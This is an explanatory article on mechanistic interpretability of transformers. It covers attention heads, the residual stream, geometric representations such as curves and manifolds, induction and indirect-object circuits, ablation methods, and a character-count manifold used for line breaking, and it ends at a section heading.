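# Attention heads and the geometric structures that explain network behaviour

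## What are attention heads, and what is geometric structure in a network?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text. Training sets its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, but the people who train it usually cannot say what a particular weight does. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies a trained network's weights and internal activity to work out how it computes its outputs.

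Explanations of a network's behaviour often take one of two forms. A head-level account identifies some of the network's attention heads, which are small parallel units inside its layers, and describes what each one does, such as copying a name from earlier in the text. A geometric account describes a shape in the network's internal activity, such as a curve along which some quantity grows, and explains the behaviour by what the layers do to that shape. It is not obvious how the two fit together, and understanding why requires some definitions.

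### Tokens and the residual stream

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The small models that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues analysed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding table gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of numbers in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

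From then on, each token position has a running vector, which Elhage and colleagues call the residual stream. Every layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back in. A layer "reads from" the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of weights, and "writes to" it by adding another vector. After the last layer, one more matrix, the unembedding, converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities.

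Layers alternate between two types, attention and MLP (multilayer perceptron). An MLP layer multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original length. It processes each position separately, so only attention layers move information between positions. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, so an explanation that mentions only heads leaves a lot out.

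The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special role, because rotating the whole space and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match would give a network with the same outputs. So there is little point in asking what a single coordinate means. Any meaning in the stream belongs to a direction or a subspace, which is a lower-dimensional part of the space, like a plane in three dimensions.

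### One attention layer, step by step

An attention layer contains several heads that run in parallel. For example, the models in Elhage and colleagues' study typically had 12 heads per layer, each with 64 dimensions, and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions.

To compute its output at a destination position d, an attention head h multiplies the vector x(d) by a weight matrix to get a query, a short vector of 64 numbers. It multiplies the vector x(s) at each source position s (d and every position before it) by a second matrix to get a key, also 64 numbers long. The score for each source is the dot product of the query with that source's key, divided by the square root of 64. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives non-negative weights that sum to one. These weights are the head's attention pattern, A(h; d, s). If the pattern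 over three source positions is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the head is said to attend mostly to the first.

A third matrix turns each x(s) into a value, again 64 numbers. The head averages the values, weighted by the pattern, and a fourth matrix expands the average to the full 768 numbers. Nothing nonlinear happens between the third matrix and the fourth, so one can multiply them together into a single matrix, W_OV(h). The layer's output at position d is then a double sum, over heads and over source positions:

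output(d) = Σ_h Σ_s A(h; d, s) · W_OV(h) · x(s)

Many descriptions of attention instead lay the heads' short vectors end to end and multiply the result by one large output matrix. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives exactly the sum above. The formula leaves out bias terms and layer normalisation, which rescales each vector before it enters a layer. The neighbouring weights can absorb most of this rescaling, but not a factor that varies with the input.

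The query and key matrices affect the output only through the pattern A. Together they make up the QK circuit, which determines where a head attends. The value and output matrices make up the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies or transforms from those positions. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) points out that anyone can plot an attention pattern and look at it, whereas a value vector is a dense list of numbers, none of which has to correspond to anything with a name. The plot can still mislead. Elhage and colleagues note that a head with nothing relevant to attend to will sometimes put most of its weight on a default token whose value vector is close to zero. The head then moves almost no information, even though its attention pattern looks strong.

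The separation also limits what a head can do. In a one-layer model without MLPs, a head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The source token is "keep" in both cases, so W_OV(h) · x(s) is the same vector and only the attention weight on it can differ. Elhage and colleagues often saw errors of this type in their one-layer models.

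W_OV(h) is a 768 by 768 matrix, but it passes its input through a bottleneck of 64 numbers, so a head can write only into one 64-dimensional subspace of the stream. Such a matrix is called low-rank. Each head also has its own softmax. If two heads always had identical attention patterns, we could add their W_OV matrices and treat them as a single larger head. We generally cannot do this when their patterns differ, because a single head applies the same attention weights to everything it moves. For example, a head that moves the gender of a noun from position 3 cannot be merged with one that moves a punctuation mark from position 9. However, the layer ends by adding the heads' outputs together. A later layer receives this sum already mixed into the rest of the stream, and nothing in the vector marks which head wrote what.

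### Features, subspaces and manifolds

An activation is the vector a network computes at a given point for a given input, and activation space is the space these vectors lie in. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the text being in French. The simplest hypothesis is that each feature has its own direction, and an activation is a sum of these directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition.

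A single direction is enough to represent a property that is either present or absent, but it works less well for the day of the week. Suppose a model placed the days along one direction, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Sunday and Monday would sit at opposite ends even though they are neighbours in the calendar. "Two days later" would mean adding 2, except from Saturday and Sunday, where adding 2 goes past 6. No single threshold could separate Sunday and Monday from the other days.

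With two dimensions, the model can place the days on a circle, each 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees on from the last. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Every pair of neighbouring days is the same distance apart. "Two days later" is a rotation by 102.9 degrees from any day, which a single matrix can carry out. The rotation needs both coordinates, since Tuesday and Sunday share the first and differ only in the second.

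The two dimensions form a subspace of the 768-dimensional space. The circle within them is a manifold, meaning a curve (or, in other cases, a curved surface) along which a quantity varies continuously. One number, the angle, gives a point's position on the circle, but the circle itself needs at least two dimensions of flat space.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, make this precise by writing an activation as a sum with one term for each feature present in the input. Each term is an intensity times a unit vector. If a feature's vector is always the same, the feature is a single direction. If the vector changes with the feature's value, it traces out a shape within a subspace. When nearby values get nearby vectors and no two values share a vector, this shape has the same connectedness as the set of values, so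 an interval becomes a curve, a cycle becomes a loop, and separate values become separate points.

Their argument also explains why a curve might bend through more dimensions than it seems to need. Layers read the stream through linear maps. If a quantity z lies along a straight line, a linear map can recover only z or a scaled and shifted version of it. If z is temperature, for example, a measure of how comfortable the weather is should peak in the middle of the range, and no linear map of z does that. Adding a second coordinate proportional to z² makes such a peak possible. More coordinates allow more functions, and the line becomes a curve that winds through several dimensions. The number of characters so far in a line of text may lie on such a curve. Other quantities, such as belief states, need several dimensions from the outset. A belief state is a probability distribution over the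 hidden states of the process that generates the data.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a test for whether a shape is one two-dimensional feature or two separate features. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude might split into independent parts, but the circle of days of the week does not, because a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0.

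The invented circle is a simplified version of one that Engels and colleagues reported in real language models, where the interpretation is less settled. Seven points in a ring, one for each day, do not by themselves show that the arcs between them represent anything. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested that a model placing "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday would be evidence that they do. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) have since argued in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the days behave more like seven discrete states than a continuous ring.

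### Finding a shape and testing a part

Activations with 768 dimensions can't be plotted directly, but principal component analysis can reduce them to a few. It finds the direction along which a cloud of activations varies most, then the perpendicular direction along which it varies next most, and so on. A plot of the first two or three of these directions, called principal components, often shows the cloud's shape, but it can also flatten that shape by leaving out the rest. Modell and colleagues replotted the real weekday circle with a third component and found that the circle also moves up and down along that component.

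A linear probe is a linear function that a researcher fits to predict some property from activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it, which is why *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classes probing as correlational.

In ablation, researchers remove or neutralise part of the model, for instance by replacing a head's output with zeros, and measure what changes. They can ablate a subspace as well as a head, so they can use the same kind of test for explanations based on heads and those based on geometric structure.

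### Two meanings of "geometry"

Everything so far concerns activation geometry. The weights stay fixed, the inputs vary, and the shape is the one that the resulting activations form.

Researchers also speak of the geometry of the loss landscape, where the data is fixed and the weights vary, rather than the reverse. The loss measures how badly a network predicts its data. The possible weights form a space with one dimension for each weight, so each point is an entire network, and the loss is the height of the landscape at that point. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which means moving downhill.

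A network with only two weights, a and b, shows how the two geometries differ. It outputs a · b · x for an input x, and the right answer is x. The loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the lowest points form a curved valley that passes through (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25). All the networks in the valley give the same outputs, but the intermediate activation a · x doubles between the first of these points and the second. Rotating the residual stream of a transformer similarly moves the weights to a new point with the same loss, while the cloud of activations rotates without changing shape.

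A network's location in weight space is therefore a poor guide to the shape of its representations. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (Maiorca, 2026) starts from the observation that two networks trained from different random weights end up at different minima, with incompatible coordinates, but may still arrange the same concepts in similar ways. People who study the loss landscape usually measure something like the width and flatness of the valley around the trained weights, and one statistic for this is the local learning coefficient.

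### Parts and patterns

Attention heads are parts of a network whose number and size engineers fix before training. A shape in activation space is a pattern in the activations the network produces, which researchers find after training by running many inputs through it. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, makes a similar distinction with an analogy from programming, comparing shapes to data structures and computations to the operations that act on them.

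These definitions don't require attention heads and geometric structures to correspond. Suppose that an attention layer writes the circle of days into the residual stream. One head might write both coordinates, two heads might write one coordinate each, or all twelve might write partial, distorted versions that form the circle only when added together. The next layer could receive the same vector in all three cases. A single head also has 64 dimensions to write into, which is enough for many circles. A valley in the loss landscape is a property of all the weights together, and may or may not align with the divisions between heads.

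Heads and geometric structures may still match. A head has a single attention pattern, so if building a shape takes information from two different places in the text, two different heads may well supply it, each with a recognisable job. Interpretability researchers have mostly worked on that expectation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) observes that most studies of attention have used heads as their primary units, even though a layer can spread one computation across several heads. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) takes the firmer view that networks do not naturally decompose into architectural components at all, whether heads, neurons or whole layers.

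## Why were heads treated as the parts of a transformer, and do their jobs hold up?

Researchers have assigned jobs to heads since at least 2019, when several groups found that the heads of a trained transformer differ a lot in what they attend to and how much they matter. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Voita and colleagues found some heads that attended by position, some that followed syntactic relations and some that picked out rare words. Voita's group could prune most of the other heads with almost no loss of quality. Michel and colleagues likewise found that a small fraction of the heads accounted for most of a model's performance on many tasks.

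Engineers can still use these differences. Standard attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention needs less computation because it keeps a running summary of fixed size, but it is worse at retrieving exact details from far back. Many recent models use standard attention in some layers and linear attention in the rest. Tan and colleagues, at Alibaba, mixed the two within each layer instead. They used interpretability methods to find the heads that retrieval depended on, kept standard attention for those and switched the others to linear attention. With seven linear heads for every standard one, their model matched the long-context performance of a model with three linear layers for every standard one. This is decent evidence that heads are better units than layers, but not that they are better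 than other possible units, such as subspaces that several heads write to.

### Induction on one short sequence

Showing that a head matters doesn't explain how it works. The standard example of a mechanism built from heads is induction, which Elhage and colleagues described in 2021. In the sequence "Tom Reed met Ann and Tom", with one token per word, a sensible guess for the next token is "Reed", because "Reed" followed "Tom" earlier. A transformer can make this guess with two heads in different layers.

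The head in the earlier layer is a previous-token head, which attends from each position to the one before it. At position 2, it attends to position 1 and copies information about "Tom" into the residual stream, in a different subspace from the one that holds "Reed". The vector at position 2 now represents both that the current token is "Reed" and that the previous token was "Tom". The head does the same at the other positions, so the vector for "met" also includes the information that "Reed" came before it.

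The head in the later layer is the induction head. At position 6, it computes a query from the current token, "Tom". Its key matrix reads the subspace that the previous-token head wrote to, so the query matches the key at position 2. Suppose the score there is 8 and the scores at the other five positions are 0. Since e⁸ is about 2,981, the softmax gives position 2 a weight of 2,981/2,986, or 0.998. The OV circuit then copies "Reed" from position 2 and raises its score as the next token. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes these two operations as matching, which the queries and keys carry out, and copying. The mechanism needs at least two layers because the vector at position 2 holds no information about what came before it until the previous-token head has acted.

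This makes a good case for treating heads as units. Each head's job can be described in a sentence, and the mechanism works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. Researchers can also test for it without a particular task in mind, by giving a model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checking whether a head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence of the current one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reported that such heads form abruptly, early in training, and proposed that they drive in-context learning, which is a model's ability to predict later tokens better by using earlier ones. The abrupt change did not coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings, and it also appeared in small models trained on a different dataset.

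*Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) recounts that ablating induction heads removed most in-context learning. It also describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2023), who removed heads one at a time, starting with those that scored lowest on copying. The model's total copying ability fell almost linearly from the start, whereas it would have barely changed at first if a few heads did all the copying. So nearly all heads may do some of the copying, even if only a small group stands out for where they attend.

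### The indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to explain a less artificial behaviour in the same way. They gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next token should be "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average gap between the two scores was 3.56, a difference that makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

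To find the heads responsible, they introduced a technique called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original with one head's output replaced by its output from the altered sentence, and let the change travel only along certain routes. To find heads that directly affect the answer, for example, they let the change reach the final scores through the residual stream and the MLPs but not through any later head. If the gap between the scores for "Mary" and "John" shrank a lot, the head's direct contribution mattered.

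Wang and colleagues singled out three heads in layers 9 and 10, which on average put 0.59 of their attention on the correct name. To check what each head would output if it attended only to a given name, they multiplied the vector for that name by the head's W_OV and then by the unembedding. For all three heads, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called these three heads name movers.

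This left the question of why the name movers attend to "Mary" rather than "John". Wang and colleagues patched the routes from earlier heads into the name movers' queries and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer their attention away from "John". Then they patched the routes into the values of those four heads, and so on back through the network. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes:

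| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | "went" | first "John" | Copy "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it was |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | Give the same signal by way of induction |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
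| Name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | Raise the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name movers | final "to" | "Mary" | Lower the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name movers | final "to" | varies | Raise the score of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

When Wang and colleagues ablated every head outside the circuit, the score gap stayed at 87% of its original size. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, as their account holds, then repeating both names should cause more errors. When they added "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model wrongly scored "John" higher 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when they added an extra mention of "John" instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

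The circuit does not account for the MLPs, though, and removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the model's ability to do the task. The label "induction head" also fits these heads' attention pattern but is misleading about what they contribute. An ordinary induction head at the second "John" would attend to "went" and raise the score of "went", which is useless here. These heads do attend to "went", but later heads mainly use their output to locate the first "John". When Wang and colleagues altered the position information in the output of the induction and duplicate-token heads, the score gap fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the name but kept its position, it fell by less than 8% as much. They did not work out how the position gets into the output.

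### What an ablation measures

To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The score gap fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. When they repeated path patching on the damaged model, they found other heads doing the name movers' job, and they named the eight with the largest effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these behave much like weak name movers, two copy both names about equally, one mostly copies "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses. Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, but did not test this.

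Ablation can understate what heads contribute, because later heads may compensate for their removal. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the name movers add 3 to the score gap. When a researcher removes them, later heads receive a different residual stream and together add 2.8 more than before, so the gap falls by only 0.2. That drop correctly measures how much worse the model does without the name movers, but they were contributing 3. Path patching along the direct route gives a figure much closer to 3, because it doesn't let later heads respond.

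So a small effect under ablation is weak evidence that a head does nothing. Backup heads also got their name from what they do in a broken network, which may not be what they do in an intact one. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, warn that such reactions may be artefacts of patching and not part of how the unpatched model works. They studied Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, and found that the two components with the largest direct effects on an answer had much smaller effects once later components could respond. They could not explain this satisfactorily.

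The result also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the head's output. Wang and colleagues used the head's average output over sentences with the same structure but different names. They chose this over zeros because later components may rely on a head's average output. The substitution removes information about which name the head was writing but preserves the fact that it was writing a name. This kind of ablation can reveal only the part of a head's job that varies across the chosen sentences.

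The hardest test compared the circuit with the whole model after removing the same heads from both. The two stayed close when random sets of heads, or a whole class, were removed. A further search built up sets one head at a time, choosing each head to make the circuit and the model disagree as much as possible. Some of these sets produced a difference of 3.09, almost as large as the original gap of 3.56. The sets mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation. The circuit describes the intact model well on these sentences, but it doesn't reliably predict what happens when several heads are missing.

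### Does a label survive on other text?

All of these labels come from one family of sentences. GPT-2 small uses the same 144 heads for every kind of text, so it would be surprising if three of them only moved names into the indirect-object position.

Lieberum and colleagues tried to find out whether a label for a head's job applied beyond the task that had suggested it. They gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions with answers marked A to D. They found that 32 of the model's 5,120 heads, together with 13 MLP layers, accounted for 80% of the positive direct effect on the correct letter's score. These included "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. The queries and keys of these heads needed only three dimensions. In one head they plotted, the keys for A, B, C and D formed four clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron,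 and the query pointed towards the cluster for the right answer.

The meaning of these heads was hard to state, even though their job was obvious and their geometry was tidy. Lieberum and colleagues concluded that the heads use a partly general feature for list position along with something specific to the letters. If each corner of the shape stood only for a place in the list, such as first or second, changing the labels should not matter. But when they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the loss that the heads had accounted for. With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads seemed to contribute nothing, although Chinchilla as a whole also did badly on that version.

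Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, took the opposite approach. They built a tool for looking at what a head does across ordinary text, and used it on heads in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The tool displays passages on which a head attends strongly. It also breaks down attention scores into features. If the vector at the destination is roughly a sum of features, Σ_i a_i f_i, and the vector at the source is another such sum, Σ_j b_j f_j, then the score is, up to scaling,

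Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j · (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j)

where W_QK combines the query and key matrices. Every pair of features makes its own contribution, so a researcher can list the largest ones. The features come from a separately trained dictionary of about 10 million. Luger and colleagues describe four heads, and the labels fare differently in each.

The fuzzy induction head is the easiest case. On a poem, it attends strongly from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not occurred before, so this can't be literal induction. The largest feature pair matched an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a line break after an "ee" sound, and the OV circuit then copied the line break as an ordinary induction head would. Luger and colleagues also found heads that match words across languages, antonyms, and family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle". The head still performs induction on ordinary text, as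 long as we define a match by features instead of tokens. The standard test for induction heads only detects literal repeats, so it misses these matches.

The line-width head was named in earlier work on how the model decides when to start a new line. It attends from one line break to the previous one, which helps compute the line's width. It also attends between the parts of a year. The tokeniser splits years from 1000 to 1999 into a "1" and three more digits, so 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from the "776" to the "1". Its third behaviour is to attend between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". When Luger and colleagues applied principal component analysis to the head's queries, keys and outputs, the three behaviours formed separate clusters in each. They are fairly confident that the head is polysemantic, meaning that it has several unrelated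 functions. But they had not fully described how it handles years. Trying every year in a fixed prompt showed that the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, which neither the attention patterns nor the feature pairs had suggested.

A head can be polysemantic without sharing its functions with other heads. An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so a later layer can't recover from that neuron alone which of its functions was active. A head can write to many directions, so it could use a different one for each function. Luger and colleagues have not established whether the line-width head does this, or whether its functions are also spread over other heads, which would be attention superposition.

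Anthropic researchers had already traced how Haiku's answer-selection head handles multiple-choice questions, where it does the same job as Chinchilla's correct letter heads. On ordinary text, none of the passages that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model classified sentiment and wrote dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied something from the attended position, while the QK circuit matched content the model had marked as relevant with a position where it was about to produce such content. Each case involved different features. The features for relevant content were nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key matrix mapped them close together, which suggests that the head treats them as the same kind of thing.

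Luger and colleagues' best guess is that this head has one broad job, but they say they aren't fully convinced. They had looked at only a handful of examples and, more importantly, couldn't state the job precisely enough to test it. "Copies whatever is relevant" fits nearly anything a head might do, so it is hard to refute. If the guess is right, "answer selection" correctly describes one use of the head but is too narrow a name for it.

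The last of the four seems to pick out the odd one in a set. Given Madrid, Messi and Modrić, it attends from "Madrid" to "Messi", even though Modrić played for Real Madrid. To test this, Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences of the form "[five cities] are all cities in [country]", in which one city was foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

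The mechanism is also visible in the geometry of the head's queries and keys. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular and −1 that they are opposite. After subtracting averages, a country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities and +0.01 with the keys of other cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17, so the head's weights flip the sign. The country's own cities therefore get low scores, and the softmax shifts attention from them to the remaining tokens. The head-level and geometric accounts describe the same mechanism here, at least on these sentences.

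The head's behaviour was messier on ordinary text. Some passages on which it was active had nothing to do with places, and in others all the places came from the same region, so none was the odd one out. In one passage, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") put 0.87 of its attention on the word "a". This made sense because the passage was about Zambia and an earlier head had written Zambian features there. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell to 0.08. But nobody could have worked out from the tokens why "Ivory" attended to "a". Luger and colleagues think they have isolated only part of what the head does with places.

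These case studies can't show what proportion of heads have several jobs. Luger and colleagues chose the line-width head because its behaviours separated so cleanly, and their tool steers users towards heads that are extreme in some way. They also examined one pair of positions at a time, so their method would miss a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B", which a head could follow simply by giving A a higher score.

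### Do different tasks use different circuits?

In a larger study, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) started from six tasks, including addition, the indirect-object task and multiple-choice science questions, and examined five models. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they scored every head and MLP block with an automated approximation to patching and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of these lists.

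They asked whether the circuit is consistent, meaning that the same components recur from example to example, and whether it is specific, meaning that ablating it hurts its own task more than ablating another task's circuit would. The circuits were consistent, covering a median of 88.6% or 78.4% of an example's list, depending on the scoring method. But they were hardly specific. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating a different task's circuit. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were specific but not consistent. The difference in accuracy was 29.4 or 26.8 points, but only about 4% of an example's neurons were in the task's circuit.

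This is weaker evidence against heads than it seems, because many of the circuits consist mostly of MLP blocks. In the two Gemma 2 models, one of the methods produced circuits that were more than 93% MLP blocks. Each MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so it's no surprise that unrelated tasks need the same blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks had 17 components in common, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were heads. One put most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they have nothing relevant to attend to. The other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task, which sounds a lot like what the answer-selection head does.

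Merullo and colleagues found that a task about the colours of objects used 78% of the heads in GPT-2 Medium's indirect-object circuit, and took this to mean that the two tasks share an algorithm. Li and Subramani object that a component might appear in both circuits just because every task needs it, though they accept that models may generalise well because they reuse general-purpose parts. Addition was an exception to the overall pattern, because removing the components found only in its circuit took away 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

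The disagreement between the two scoring methods is more worrying for anyone who wants to list the heads behind a behaviour, because the choice of method changed the list more than the choice of task did. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of only 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). With one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

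### Heads that depend on context

All the approaches so far need either a task or a person to read examples. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a measure that needs neither. For each head, they compute the average attention W(s, t) that a token of type s pays to a token of type t when both are present, where a type is an entry in the vocabulary. They also compute the average vector μ(t) that the head moves from tokens of type t. For a new text in which no type repeats, their prediction of what the head writes is

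ẑ = Σ_t [W(s, t) / Σ_t′ W(s, t′)] · μ(t)

with both sums over the types present. If the text contains only two types, with average attention of 0.3 and 0.1, the prediction gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. It ignores word order completely. A head's deviation is one minus the cosine similarity between this prediction and what the head really writes.

Early in training, heads have no context-dependent jobs by this measure. Adler and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the heads in Pythia models with the predicted outputs for the 1,000 most frequent token types. This barely changed the loss until shortly after training step 100. The model and the predictions diverged around the time induction heads form.

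They ranked all 144 heads in the trained GPT-2 small by a version of the deviation that first averages each head's output over many texts. The top twenty included three induction heads, all three name movers, two of the backup name movers, and five previously undocumented heads that move information about position. Duplicate-token and previous-token heads were near the bottom. A head can rank low and still depend on its context. Where a previous-token head attends in any one text depends entirely on word order, which the prediction leaves out, but the head ranks low because the errors cancel out over many texts.

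The ranking separates the earlier heads from the later ones in both of the circuits described above. The previous-token head ranks low and the induction head that reads from it ranks high. Likewise, the duplicate-token heads rank low and the name movers rank high. Adler and colleagues hypothesize that this is because the earlier heads apply the same local rule at every position, before anything has determined what the model will need to look up, and the later heads do the looking up. In "Tom Reed met Ann and Tom", the previous-token head does the same thing at every position, while the position that the induction head attends to depends on which names came earlier. They repeated the ranking on Gemma-2-2B, but nobody has catalogued that model's heads well enough to check the result.

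The measure also separates heads whose jobs sound alike. A head can deviate because its attention goes somewhere unexpected, or because the tokens it attends to have picked up unusual content from their context. Induction heads and name movers both copy something from earlier in the text, but induction heads deviate mostly for the first reason and name movers mostly for the second. Some of the highest-ranked heads still have no firm job, even though GPT-2 small is one of the most thoroughly studied transformers. Adler and colleagues describe four of the top twenty only tentatively, including one that seems to move the topic of the document, and they could not confidently characterise three others.

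They also used the deviation to look for function vectors. A function vector is the sum of some heads' average outputs on prompts that show examples of a task, such as "hot: cold, fast: slow". Adding it to an unrelated prompt like "good:" can cause the model to answer "bad". In Gemma-2-2B, they chose ten heads for each task by patching and ten by deviation, and the two sets shared only two or three heads. When the task was to name capital cities, vectors from the patching heads produced the right answer 91% of the time, and vectors from the deviation heads about 1%. Both sets worked for antonyms. Depending on how the vector was built, the patching heads scored 57% or 82%, and the deviation heads 79% or 76%. Finding one set of heads that can supply the antonym task therefore doesn't show that no other heads can.

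## How do several heads build and use one curve?

Emails, court rulings and scanned articles often have lines of limited width. To predict such text, a language model has to detect when a line is about to run out of room, although it has no image of the page. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2025) explains much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The paper describes both the heads involved and the shapes they build, so it helps show what each kind of account adds.

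In one prompt, lines wrap at 50 characters and the last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters. Adding a space and the word "aluminum" would bring the line to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number is changed to 50, the next word is "tin", which brings the line to 46 and fits. Haiku gets both right. It has to count the characters in the current line, estimate the maximum width, subtract the first from the second, and compare the result with the length of a word it has not written yet. None of these numbers is in the input. The model receives each token as a vocabulary entry with no length attached, and an earlier line shows only that its words fit and that the next word did not.

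Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

### A curve for the character count

The first quantity the model needs is the number of characters since the last line break. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 2 over all tokens with that count. Six principal components capture 95% of the variance in these 150 averages. The averages form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and has a more complicated twist in the next three.

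A linear probe could also predict the count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that its predictions explained 98.5% of the variation in the count. A linear probe can do well on a curve such as a helix, which advances steadily along its axis, so this result doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

Gurnee and colleagues first found the curve through features. Ten features in their dictionary respond to the character count, each over its own range. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so a count of 50 activates both. The ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts two features are active, and their relative strengths show where the count lies between them. When Gurnee and colleagues rebuilt the 150 averages from these ten features alone, the rebuilt averages followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the features.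 They call this a duality, because the same representation is both a set of ten features and a single curve that the features tile.

They ran two experiments to check that the model uses the curve. In the first, they ablated the subspace in one early layer, and the loss rose a lot only where the next token was a line break. In the second, they changed the count without removing it. If μ(c) is the average activation at count c, they replaced the activation a at the end of the "aluminum" prompt with

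a − μ(42) + μ(c)

for a range of values of c. They did this in three adjacent early layers and made a matching change at the token before. Swapping only the part of the average that lies in the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line. That is much stronger evidence than the probe's success.

The model represents the count on a curve in six dimensions, which is a compromise between a straight line and 150 perpendicular directions. A line would need to be very long to keep 150 counts far enough apart to tell them from noise, and layer normalisation removes most differences in length anyway. Perpendicular directions would keep the counts apart but take up a lot of the residual stream. On the curve, the vectors have similar lengths and neighbouring counts are still distinguishable, but distant counts interfere with each other slightly. As two counts move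 apart, the similarity between their vectors falls below zero and then rises above it again, a pattern Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. They showed that the same pattern appears when an idealised set of 150 vectors, each similar only to its neighbours, is compressed into five dimensions as accurately as possible.

### How counting heads build the curve

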